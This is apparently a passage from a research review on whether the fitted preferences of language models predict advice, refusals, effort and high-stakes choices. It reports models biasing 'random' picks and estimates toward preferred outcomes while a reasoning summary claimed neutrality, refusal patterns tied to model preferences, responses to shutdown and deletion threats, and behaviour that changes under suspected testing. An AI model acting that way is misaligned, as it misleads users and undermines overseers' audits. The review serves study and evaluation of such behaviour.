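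The probe forecasts choices by giving each task a single score in a particular context. Unlike tradeoff weights, it does not provide an exchange rate between objectives, and it requires access to the model's internal activity in that context. However, researchers do not need to collect choices again for every new role. They could also use the probe to decide when to check old weights. If a new prompt changes how the probe ranks a fixed set of tasks, weights fitted under the old prompt may no longer apply.

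That check would be less reliable after retraining. Gilg and colleagues found some transfer to versions of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, that other researchers had trained to have different characters, including one that hides malicious intent behind helpful advice. But with a version of Qwen trained to be a sadist, a probe trained on either the assistant or the sadist predicted almost nothing about the other's preferences. Anyone relying on such a probe would need to revalidate it whenever the model's training changes.

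## From stated choices to advice, refusals and effort

Most tests so far used one set of choices between listed options to predict another. People who rely on a language model may care more about other things it does, such as what it advises, which requests it refuses and how hard it works. Suppose a delivery agent's choices show that it favors one shop's parcels over another's. It might also recommend that shop to customers, or search longer for the addresses on its parcels. Or the preference might show up only when someone asks the agent to choose.

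### Stated values and described actions

Psychologists use the term value-action gap for the difference between what people say they value and what they do, as when someone supports recycling but throws everything in one bin. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, looked for a similar gap in seven language models. They asked about 56 values in 132 settings, each combining one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as work or religion. A model first stated how far it agreed with a value. Separately, it chose between two descriptions of actions, one expressing the value and the other rejecting it. For example, when the setting was work in India, a model disagreed with social power as a value but chose the description of someone who makes the team's decisions and enforces deadlines.

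The two answers conflicted in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 comparisons for each model. Shen and colleagues emphasize the F1 score, which here measures how well the stated values identify the cases where the model picked the rejecting action. It averaged 0.56 out of 1 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The scores are low partly because the models seldom rejected a value, and F1 tends to be low for rare answers.

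The published figures imply that GPT-4o-mini picked the rejecting action about 16% of the time. A simple baseline that always predicts the other action would therefore be wrong about as often as predictions from the model's stated values, which were wrong 15.5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the same baseline would be wrong only about 3% of the time, compared with 19% for the stated values.

The models in this study also chose only among descriptions of actions. They had no team to manage and did nothing after choosing, so the test is closer to a change of wording than to a new kind of behavior.

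### From word associations to ratings

Psychologists also infer preferences from people's word associations. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each. GPT-4o, accessed through its public website, matched its own name with pleasant words and Gemini's with unpleasant ones 98% of the time.

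The preference disappeared when Lehr and colleagues used the interface for software developers, where GPT-4o gets no instructions saying which model it is. The figure there was 53%, about chance level. GPT-4o seemed to favor whichever model it identified as. Adding a line that said it was ChatGPT raised the figure to 94%, and telling it that it was Gemini lowered the figure to 0.2%.

Lehr and colleagues then tested whether this preference affected decisions with apparent consequences. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated job candidates who praised one AI model and dismissed another, as well as security software and medical chatbots built on one of the models. In 20 of 24 tests, they rated the option linked to their assigned identity significantly higher. For example, when GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it gave 5.17 out of 7 to a candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini.

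The direction of the preference usually carried over to the ratings, but its strength predicted them poorly. When its instructions included its true identity, Gemini favored itself over GPT for 99% of the words, slightly more than GPT-4o favored itself over Gemini. Yet Gemini gave almost identical ratings to security software built on the two models, and rated the medical chatbot built on Gemini slightly lower. GPT-4o favored its assigned identity in all 12 of its tests.

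### Donation advice and refusals

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared one set of preferences with several kinds of behavior. The researchers tested five unnamed leading models from two companies on 72 entities that could receive donations. For each of the 2,556 possible pairs, they asked five times which entity had the more positive impact on the world, then ranked the entities by the answers.

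In separate conversations, a simulated user said they had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two entities to give it to. The ranking implied by this advice correlated with the preference ranking at 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

These correlations are less impressive because the questions are so similar. A model that answers both by judging which entity does more good will give consistent answers, even if it has no preference about where the money goes. The format of the questions may have affected the correlations more than their topic did. Slama and colleagues also asked the models to rank 36 entities in a single list by how good they were for the world. This ranking correlated with the original one at 0.91 to 0.92, slightly less than the advice about pairs did, although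 the advice covered all 72 entities.

Refusals differ more from stated choices than advice does. Models often declined to give donation advice, so Slama and colleagues normally started the model's reply for it or instructed it to begin by agreeing to help. For this test they used neither technique and repeated each question until the model gave a usable answer, up to 100 times. Models needed more attempts for questions about entities they ranked lower. The correlation between the ranking based on attempts and the models' original ranking was between 0.57 and 0.83.

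That result describes each entity's total across many questions, and individual questions were much harder to predict. A regression using both entities' preference scores explained between 5% and 31% of the variation in the number of attempts. In that regression, refusals were also more common than expected when both entities ranked low. Slama and colleagues conclude that two disliked entities together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The same pattern could arise if models also refused more often when two entities were close in rank, which would be expected if near-ties are harder to decide.

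The reasons given for refusing also varied with the ranking. In three models, 96% to 99% of refusals about the top quarter of entities described the donation as the user's personal decision. For the bottom quarter, the share was 51% to 61%, and refusals more often cited a need to stay neutral. A user who saw only one such refusal could not tell that it depended on the model's ranking of the entity.

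### Accuracy when a donation depends on it

Slama and colleagues next tested whether models do better work when a preferred entity benefits. A simulated user asked for help with a yes-or-no question about a short passage and promised to donate a $1,000 prize to a named entity if the answer was right. The questions came from BoolQ, a standard reading test.

On the larger of two question sets, two models were more accurate for entities they preferred more, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. A third model had a correlation of −0.24, but this negative relationship was statistically significant only on the smaller set. The other two models showed no clear relationship. The positive effects were tiny. The model with the strongest correlation answered 88.9% of the questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 questions out of 9,427.

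Refusals on these reading questions were just as mixed. Two models never refused. One refused more when a less preferred entity would benefit, one refused more when a more preferred entity would, and the fifth showed no significant pattern. The preference ranking therefore did not predict refusals in general, although it had predicted refusals to give donation advice in all five models.

The researchers also gave the models harder tasks that required searching the web or running code, drawn from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. They found no significant difference in success rates between each model's five most and five least preferred entities. But the test could have detected only fairly large effects, and would have missed one as small as the effect on the reading questions. If a model solved 70% of the GAIA tasks and its 2,650 runs were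 independent, the gap would have to be about 3.5 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. With 800 runs on Cybench, it would have to be about 6 points.

Slama and colleagues ran the study partly out of concern about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, but they note that they did not measure sandbagging directly. They kept the models' reasoning to a minimum and think the results probably reflect associations learned in training more than deliberate pursuit of a goal.

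### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested effort on tasks where quality can vary more. They first replicated *Utility Engineering* by fitting utilities for seven models, which predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4%. The outcomes were saving different numbers of people of various religions or nationalities, saving different numbers of animals, and adopting various political policies. Many of the held-out choices were probably easy to predict, because options could differ greatly in the number of lives saved, and the fitted utilities almost always rose with that number.

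The experiment then worked as follows:

1. The model wrote an essay, an abstract for a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure, or a translation from Chinese to English.
2. The prompt described a competition. If the model's work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome.
3. The model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third.
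4. Three other language models compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

The judges' combined verdict was a tie in more than half of the 8,400 pairs. In the rest, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Grant abstracts came closest, at 53.8%, while translations for the preferred outcome won slightly less than half the time.

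This result would be hard to interpret on its own, because the models might have been unable to improve their work, the judges might have missed real improvements, or the models might have ignored everything in the prompt about the prize. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three positive controls, which are comparisons that should show a difference if the method works.

| Comparison | Wins for the first version |
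|---|---|
| Preferred outcome vs. less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for maximum effort vs. no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer vs. "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome vs. no outcome | 40.5% |

The appeal for effort worked in 25 of the 28 combinations. For example, it made the failure reports about 66 words longer and the essays more coherent, so the models could do better and the judges could detect the improvement. But the appeal is a direct instruction, while a prize only gives the model a possible reason to try harder. The test with harmful outcomes is a closer comparison because it also depends on the model responding to the prize. When winning would fund something like a weapon aimed at an ethnic group, the models that didn't refuse produced worse work, so they had evidently taken the prize into account.

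The harmful prizes also complicate Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion that elicited preferences do not act as incentives. They chose these prizes because models have probably been trained to oppose them, but did not include them in any model's fitted ranking, where they would presumably have come near the bottom. The models may therefore work less hard for outcomes they strongly oppose, even if they don't work harder for outcomes they prefer.

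### Objections and replies

Among other objections, readers of the study argued in an online discussion that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The authors replied that the harmful prizes had changed behavior in the same kind of prompt, and that the models seldom expressed suspicion in their written reasoning and more often took the scenario at face value. The first reply is only partly convincing, since a model might avoid helping with a weapon even in a scenario it considers fictional.

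Another objection was that models already write as well as they can, because their training rewards quality so heavily. The authors pointed to a further test that compared work for preferred outcomes with work from a plain version of the prompt. Appeals for effort had easily beaten the plain version, but work for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of the comparisons, so the models could have written better for those outcomes and didn't. Training could still have broken the link between preferences and quality. A reader suggested testing models that have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, and nobody has done this.

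One commenter cited *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) as evidence that preferences drive behavior. In that study, models rated their motivation for various tasks and chose between them, and in a separate experiment another model judged their effort on each task. The authors replied that their test held the task constant and changed only the outcome. A model that says it likes a task may be predicting that it will do the task well. The same problem would arise with the task choices in Wang and colleagues' study. Even if the models did better on their favorite tasks, they might have chosen those tasks because they were good at them.

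Other readers asked how people would behave in the same experiment. The authors agreed that a human comparison would be useful but said they couldn't afford one. A person might sincerely prefer saving 1,000 lives to saving one and still write much the same essay in either case, especially if they always try to write well. Without a human comparison, the result shows that the utilities failed to predict effort, but it is weaker evidence that models lack something people have.

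### Random picks, estimates and failed payments

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that a model's preferences can influence its answers even when the user has asked for something else. They call this value leakage.

In one experiment, models rated 100 leisure activities, such as a hike or a hunting trip, from 0 to 100 by how much they liked each one. In new conversations, a group of friends in Los Angeles asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random. For GPT-5.5, an activity's rating correlated at 0.82 with how often the model picked it.

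The correlation fell to 0.53 when GPT-5.5 could look up the exact time and use the digits as a source of randomness. The model often looked up the time before deciding which digits would mean which activity. Access to a coin-flipping tool lowered the correlation to 0.14, perhaps because heads naturally stands for the first option. Two of Anthropic's Claude models showed no bias when they used the maximum amount of reasoning.

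The ratings might reflect what a model thinks is good for the user, so Betley and colleagues had the models rate that separately. The two sets of ratings were closely related. With the user-benefit ratings held constant, the models' own preferences still correlated with their picks (0.49 for GPT-5.5 and 0.39 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro). For at least one Claude model, the user-benefit ratings predicted its picks better than its own preferences did.

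In another experiment, models estimated quantities that are hard to check, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend: the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Half the prompts swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's median estimate without the bet, so a model unaffected by the bet would favor the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that favored the good cause about 90% of the time. GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time, the lowest rate among the leading models.

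In one case, the good donation would be made only if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. Its successive estimates were 54, 52.6, 48, 41 and 36 million. As the estimates fell, a summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the answer as honest and unaffected by the bet, which would have misled anyone using that description to predict the model's behavior. Gemini and Qwen more often said they were aiming for the good cause.

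This experiment shows that outcomes can influence answers, but it doesn't test fitted utilities, because Betley and colleagues only described the causes as good and bad and did not measure how much each model valued them. The user's wording may also have hinted at which answer the user wanted. In a version where the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would choose the charity, Claude models still leaned toward estimates that let the user choose, though less strongly.

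The third experiment is exploratory, but it comes closest to testing effort. Betley and colleagues asked three models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a named recipient, using a payment tool that always returned an error. They counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Separately, the models rated how much they would like a donation to each recipient. The ratings correlated with the average number of attempts at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

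There were only about 17 recipients, so a correlation of 0.42 could easily arise by chance. The researchers also left out runs in which the model refused to send the money, which removed nearly all of GPT-5.5's attempts to pay American political campaigns. And a model might give up sooner because a recipient looks suspicious, rather than because it has a weaker preference for the outcome. Still, the result suggests that preferences can affect persistence even when they don't affect the quality of writing.

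### Choosing an answer or doing better work

These studies differ in their models, outcomes and tasks, so no single comparison explains why some found an effect and others didn't. Differences between models can't be the whole explanation, because results varied even for the same model. In the giraffe experiment, Kimi K2.5 shifted its estimates toward the good cause, but in the writing competition it did not reliably write better for outcomes it preferred.

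Discretion may be necessary for preferences to affect what a model does, but it doesn't seem to be enough. In the random picks, the correlation fell as the tools left less room to interpret the result, which suggests that discretion matters. But essays leave a great deal of room for variation, and preferred outcomes made no difference there.

The results fit better with a distinction in how the model can bring about the outcome:

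| Behavior | What the model must do to favor an outcome | Did preferences matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Donation advice | Name one entity | Yes, in all five models |
| Random pick | Name one activity | Yes, in most models |
| Estimate | Give a number on one side of a threshold | Yes, to very different degrees |
| Failed payment | Try again | Probably |
| Reading question | Answer more accurately | Slightly, in two of five models |
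| Writing competition | Write better than usual | No reliable effect |

In the first three cases, the model can favor an outcome just by choosing one answer over another, without working harder. The payment task requires more persistence, but the extra step is obvious and easy. To win the competition, a model would have to improve its work without being told how. Slama and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful may also do this kind of work at about the same level whatever the prize is.

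Task difficulty is a weaker explanation. Slama and colleagues speculate that complex tasks might suppress the effect of preferences, but they found no significant difference in that effect between the reading questions and the harder tasks. The type of task may matter more than its difficulty. Before choosing the writing tasks, Zhou and Ackerman tried strong appeals for effort on standard science, mathematics and programming tests, and scores did not improve. A preferred prize is unlikely to raise a score that a direct appeal can't, so a null result on such a test is little evidence about preferences.

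The strength of the preference doesn't explain the pattern well either. In the writing competition, the preferred outcome didn't reliably win more often when the gap in utility was larger. It won 57.3% of the time in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps, but that increase came entirely from political policies and seemed to reflect worse work for policies the model ranked low, as with the harmful prizes. A trivial outcome also had one of the largest effects on estimates. Models were about as biased as ever, or more so, when the only consequence was that the user and their friend might have to run 200 meters naked.

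Prediction is clearly better when the new task resembles the original question, as the donation advice shows. But the ratings also predicted GPT-5.5's random picks, even though a request for a random pick is quite different from a request for a rating and included an explicit instruction to ignore its preferences. They predicted those picks about as well as the impact rankings predicted refusals in the models where that link was strongest.

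An experiment could separate these explanations by using the same outcomes in both kinds of task. Researchers could replace the good and bad causes in the giraffe question with outcomes from the top and bottom thirds of a model's fitted ranking, and offer the good and bad causes as prizes in the writing competition. If the fitted outcomes moved the estimates but neither kind of prize improved the essays, the type of behavior would probably explain the difference. If the good cause improved the essays but the fitted outcomes didn't move the estimates, the problem would more likely be the fitted utilities.

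The estimation task could also test exchange rates, which none of these studies did. A researcher could move the threshold progressively further from the model's usual estimate and record how far the model shifts its estimate to secure a given outcome. That distance would measure how much accuracy the model gives up for the outcome. If the fitted utilities assign equal value to saving 100 elephants and saving 10 people, the model should distort its estimate by about the same amount for either.

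## Risky behavior and higher stakes

If an AI's tradeoff weights could predict deception or other dangerous behavior, developers could use them as an early warning. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with more than 20 language models. They ranked each model's values based on its choices in dilemmas, and compared the ratings behind these rankings with the models' scores on a separate safety test.

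### Values ranked from dilemmas

Their method, LitmusValues, works as follows:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, expanded 1,040 short questions about AI behavior into more than 10,000 detailed dilemmas. The researchers drew 3,000 of these at random.
2. Each dilemma has two possible actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the values that support each action and sorted them into 16 classes, such as truthfulness, privacy and care.
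3. The model under study picks one action in each dilemma. This counts as a win for the values behind that action over the values behind the other.
4. The wins and losses give each value an Elo rating, and the ratings give a ranking.

In one dilemma, an AI discovers that another AI has been faking its test results, but exposing the deception would halt trials that are helping terminal patients. If a model chooses to report the deception, that counts as a win for truthfulness over care.

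The rankings can make a model's priorities look firmer than they are. GPT-4.1 has a rating of 1,112 for privacy, its top value, and 1,000 for care. On the usual Elo scale, this means the model chooses privacy over care only about 66% of the time when the two conflict. The ratings also don't account for how much is at stake on each side, so we can't tell from them how serious a breach of privacy the model would accept to save a life.

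The researchers also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more. The models' stated rankings correlated with their rankings from the dilemmas at −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in the dilemmas. With only 16 values, neither correlation is significantly different from zero, so the stated rankings were uninformative rather than reversed. The questions also forced the models to pick a value, and forcing a choice considerably lowered the same kind of correlation in Mahajan and colleagues' study.

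Rankings from the dilemmas were fairly similar across settings such as healthcare and education. They varied less across settings than stated rankings did across different wordings of the question. They changed much more depending on who was affected. On average, ten models ranked justice 6.9 places higher when it concerned humans than when it concerned other AI systems.

### Risky choices within the dilemmas

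Claude 3.5 Sonnet also labeled actions that involved risky behavior, such as deception or power seeking. Chiu and colleagues then calculated how much more common each risk was among chosen actions that a given value supported:

relative risk = P(risk, if the value supports the action) / P(risk, if it does not)

Power seeking was 78% less common when truthfulness supported the action (relative risk 0.22). It was 2.89 times as common when creativity supported the action, and privacy violations were 1.98 times as common when care did.

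These figures are weak evidence that values predict risky behavior, because one model labeled both the values and the risks of the same actions. An action like telling the overseers everything will, almost by definition, get the value label "truthfulness" and not the risk label "deception".

### The comparison with HarmBench

The more demanding test used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, biological weapons and misinformation. A higher score means that a model is less likely to comply. Across 28 models, the ratings of six values correlated significantly with this score:

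| Value | Correlation with HarmBench score |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.51 |
| Truthfulness | 0.43 |
| Respect | 0.40 |
| Care | −0.48 |
| Learning | −0.49 |
| Sustainability | −0.55 |

The other ten correlations were between −0.32 and 0.36. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.51 means the privacy rating would identify the safer of two randomly chosen models about 68% of the time.

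If no value mattered, 16 tests at the 5% level would yield 0.8 false positives on average, so six significant results are more than chance would usually produce. But the tests are not independent. Whenever one value wins, another loses, so one accidental pattern can produce several correlations. Many of the models are also closely related, such as the three sizes of GPT-4.1. Only sustainability would remain significant under a standard correction for running 16 tests.

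The values that mattered also differed between the two tests. Creativity had the strongest link to power seeking in the dilemmas, but its correlation with the HarmBench score was only −0.11.

A bigger problem is that the correlations compare different models, so they don't show that any one model's weights predict what that model does. Developers that do extensive safety training may produce models that both favor privacy in dilemmas and refuse harmful requests, even if neither tendency affects the other. HarmBench scores do vary greatly by developer. The Claude models scored between 84 and 98, while Mistral Small 3 scored 45. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between favoring privacy and HarmBench scores seems to disappear. The published figures give a correlation of about −0.2 for seven OpenAI models and 0.1 for five Google models, although these groups are too small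 to be conclusive.

A stronger test would be to predict the scores of models from a developer left out of the analysis. Researchers could also test whether a single model refuses harmful requests more often when they threaten something it ranks highly, such as privacy, than when they threaten something it ranks low.

HarmBench measures whether a model helps people who ask for harmful things, so even a successful forecast of its scores would not cover some of the most worrying behavior. An agent with a misgeneralized goal, like the one that ran past the coin, does the wrong thing without anyone asking, and it might still refuse every request in HarmBench.

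### Human choices at higher stakes

A model's choices when little is at stake may also be a poor guide to its choices when the stakes are higher. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, studied this question in people. They gave participants ten choices between a safe lottery that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payout would pick the safe lottery four times.

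The researchers then multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. At the highest level, the risky lottery paid $346.50 or $9. Participants made some of these choices for cash and others hypothetically. The table shows the average number of safe choices.

| Prizes | Paid in cash | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2 | – |
| 20 times larger | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 50 times larger | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 90 times larger | 7.2 | 5.3 |

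People became much more cautious as the cash prizes grew, but hardly changed their hypothetical choices. Fewer than 20 people took part at each of the two highest prize levels, and participants had already made several choices that might have influenced their later ones. Holt and Laury's follow-up, also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2005), avoided that influence by giving each person only one set of choices. Making the prizes 20 times larger raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7 for cash and from 5.6 to 5.7 for hypothetical money. Other experiments have found little or no effect of paying participants, so the size of the gap between cash and hypothetical choices may depend on the task and the amounts.

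The 2002 study also shows how two formulas that fit small stakes can give very different forecasts for large ones. Under constant relative risk aversion, the utility of a prize x is proportional to x¹⁻ʳ. Multiplying the prizes by 20 multiplies every utility by the same factor, so the formula predicts no change in choices. Under constant absolute risk aversion, utility is −exp(−ax), and multiplying the prizes by 20 has the same effect as multiplying a, the person's risk aversion, by 20. With a = 0.2, this formula predicts five safe choices at the original prizes, close to the average of 5.2 that people made. For prizes 20 times larger, it predicts nine, but people averaged only six.

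Holt and Laury found that a combination of the two formulas fitted all the cash results well. But they needed the high-stakes data to fit it, so the combination described the choices well but did not forecast them.

### Language models and larger sums

Few experiments have varied the stakes for the same language model, and the stakes in those experiments were hypothetical. The most direct test is *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026). Models chose between a sure amount and a gamble equally likely to pay half or one and a half times its average. The researchers raised this average from $10 to $10 million and found the sure amount that each model treated as equal to the gamble. The table shows how far this amount fell below the gamble's average.

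| Model | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |

Two smaller models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B, stayed within 4% of the average at every level.

A forecast based on small sums would therefore be wrong for some large ones. At $10, Claude Opus 5 treats the gamble as worth about $9.50. If that ratio held at $10 million, it would turn down a sure $9 million and gamble. But it treats the larger gamble as worth only about $8.5 million, so it would take the $9 million. The forecast would still be right for any sure amount below $8.5 million or above $9.5 million.

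In a separate experiment with gambles for tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol passed an easier test by giving the same answers when the researchers reworded the question or reversed the options. It still became more cautious as the sums grew.

Mikaelson and colleagues also told models that their tokens would determine other outcomes, such as how much computing power they got or how much money a person got. Twenty of the 42 comparisons showed a reliable change, 18 of them toward more caution. GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior did not change.

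More realistic decisions produced larger departures. In one, an AI could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. The gamble's average is 45, yet in one sampled response Claude Opus 5 chose the certain 14, explaining that it did not value independence for its own sake. If so, its choice has little to do with caution about risk, and the researcher was wrong to assume that it would prefer more autonomy. A weight inferred from gambles for money would not reveal that mistake.

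### Larger numbers in games

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number leaves the exchange rates unchanged. Under the logit rule, larger payoffs should make a model more consistent but should not reverse its usual choice. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds, and the researchers multiplied the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

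Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% across these scales, while Claude Haiku 4.5's ranged only from 37% to 45%. Grok mostly betrayed its partner at the smallest scale and mostly cooperated at the original one, so greater consistency alone can't easily explain the change. A model's expectations about its partner may also have changed.

These results may reflect the use of decimals more than the size of the stakes. The largest changes occurred when the penalties were numbers like 0.02 and 0.1, and raising the penalties from their original values to 1,000 times those values had no consistent effect. With the smallest penalties, Claude and Gemini also cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative, but the reverse was true at larger scales.

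Larger stakes can also make choices less consistent. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) scored models on an index that equals 1 when some utility function fits all of a model's choices. For choices involving risk, a Qwen model scored 0.932 when stakes were 10 times the original, 0.899 at 100 times and 0.802 at 1,000 times. Even the best-fitting weights would describe its choices less well at the highest stakes.

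### Threats of shutdown and deletion

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) varied the consequences for the model itself. Eight models, prompted to maximize their points, could pick 1, 2 or 3 and earn that many. In five versions of the game, picking 3 carried a penalty on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (most severe), such as a period of shutdown or a chance of deletion. In a sixth version, picking 2 earned free time.

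Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up the extra point once the chance of deletion reached about 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 gave it up at the lowest chance above zero, but shutdown did not affect its choices, so Opus 4.1's response to one threat to its existence would have poorly predicted its response to the other.

The researchers found coherent tradeoffs in only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, and no tradeoff in 26. These counts may understate how stable the models' priorities were, because a model that always picks 3 shows no tradeoff but is doing what the prompt asked. The criteria also required choices to change steadily with severity, which excluded GPT-4o's response to deletion even though its choices ranged from always picking 3 to never picking it.

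Some responses didn't depend on the stakes. According to the fitted curve, GPT-4o picked 3 only about 10% of the time when the shutdown level was 0, which the prompt defined as no shutdown, so the model may have been reacting to the word "shutdown".

The researchers also checked whether models avoided the penalties only because they wanted to keep earning points in later rounds. When the prompt said the current round was the last, Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices barely changed. GPT-5's response to losing some of its capabilities was no longer statistically significant, but that could be because this version had only 10 answers per level instead of 50.

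The researchers could not carry out these threats, so Wang and colleagues class the results as stated preferences. In Holt and Laury's experiment, stated choices failed to match real behavior only when the stakes were high.

### Why high-stakes predictions are hard to check

Dangerous choices may be too rare to appear in a test. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without making one, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That rate would mean about 3,000 dangerous choices in a million similar situations.

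Testers can simulate high-stakes situations, but the model may not believe they are real. Raising the stakes can make disbelief more likely, because a request to manage $10 million is less plausible than a request to manage $10, at least for a chatbot with no access to a bank account. An experiment that compares the two requests may therefore change both the amount and whether the model believes the money is real. Mikaelson and colleagues take no position on whether the models in their gambling study treated any of the consequences as real.

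A model may also suspect that it is being tested. If this changes its behavior, it can badly distort a forecast. Suppose a model takes a dangerous shortcut 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations, the evaluators will measure a rate of about 1.4%. In ordinary use, if it never suspects a test, the rate will be 10%. The same problem affects any audit of a model's tendencies before deployment, one of the forms of oversight that the UK AI Security Institute discusses in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

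Evaluators could look separately at the cases in which the model shows no suspicion that it is being tested. In this example, only 4% of cases would remain, and they would probably be the more ordinary ones. The model might also suspect a test without mentioning it.

### From common to rare behavior

A fitted utility model gives a probability even for very unlikely choices, but that probability depends heavily on the assumed form of the noise. Suppose the delivery agent can save 10 minutes by taking a route with 22 more points of collision risk. With its usual weights, the safer route has a utility 10 units higher. The logit rule predicts that the agent will take the dangerous route about once in 22,000 trips, while the Thurstonian rule, on a comparable scale, predicts about once in 56 million. The two rules are almost impossible to tell apart on ordinary choices, so a good fit to those choices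 is no reason to trust either forecast.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts harmful responses without using utilities. For each test query, the researchers estimate the probability that the model will produce a particular harmful response, even if it has never done so. They then track how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add queries, and extend the trend using an extreme-value distribution, which describes the largest values in a big sample.

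For example, suppose the highest probability of the harmful response is one in a million among 100 queries, one in 100,000 among 1,000 queries, and one in 10,000 among 10,000 queries. If the trend continues, a million queries should include one with a 1% chance of producing that response. The paper reports successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the researchers tested. The behaviors included helping with dangerous chemistry and choosing actions that would increase the AI's power.

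These forecasts assume that later queries resemble the tested ones and that the test set is large enough to show how the model responds to the most dangerous queries. The paper suggests drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast during deployment. Developers can also search deliberately for queries that produce the behavior, but this doesn't show how often users will encounter the behavior.

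Forecasting a model's behavior over more queries is also different from forecasting its behavior when the stakes are higher. A model that has answered a million questions safely may behave differently once it can transfer money, and its earlier answers don't provide a trend for predicting whether it will.

When researchers can raise the stakes gradually, they can test a trend one step at a time. Claude Opus 5's discount on gambles rose by about 10 percentage points as the average payoff went from $10 to $10 million, or roughly 1.7 points for each tenfold increase. If the rise was even, someone with data only up to $10,000 could have predicted the discount at $10 million quite well. A company could do the same with real money by predicting an agent's choices at each new level before raising its limit, and keeping the old limit if the prediction fails. This would limit the losses from a bad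 forecast, but only for decisions that come in small versions, which may not include an AI's choice about whether to resist being shut down.
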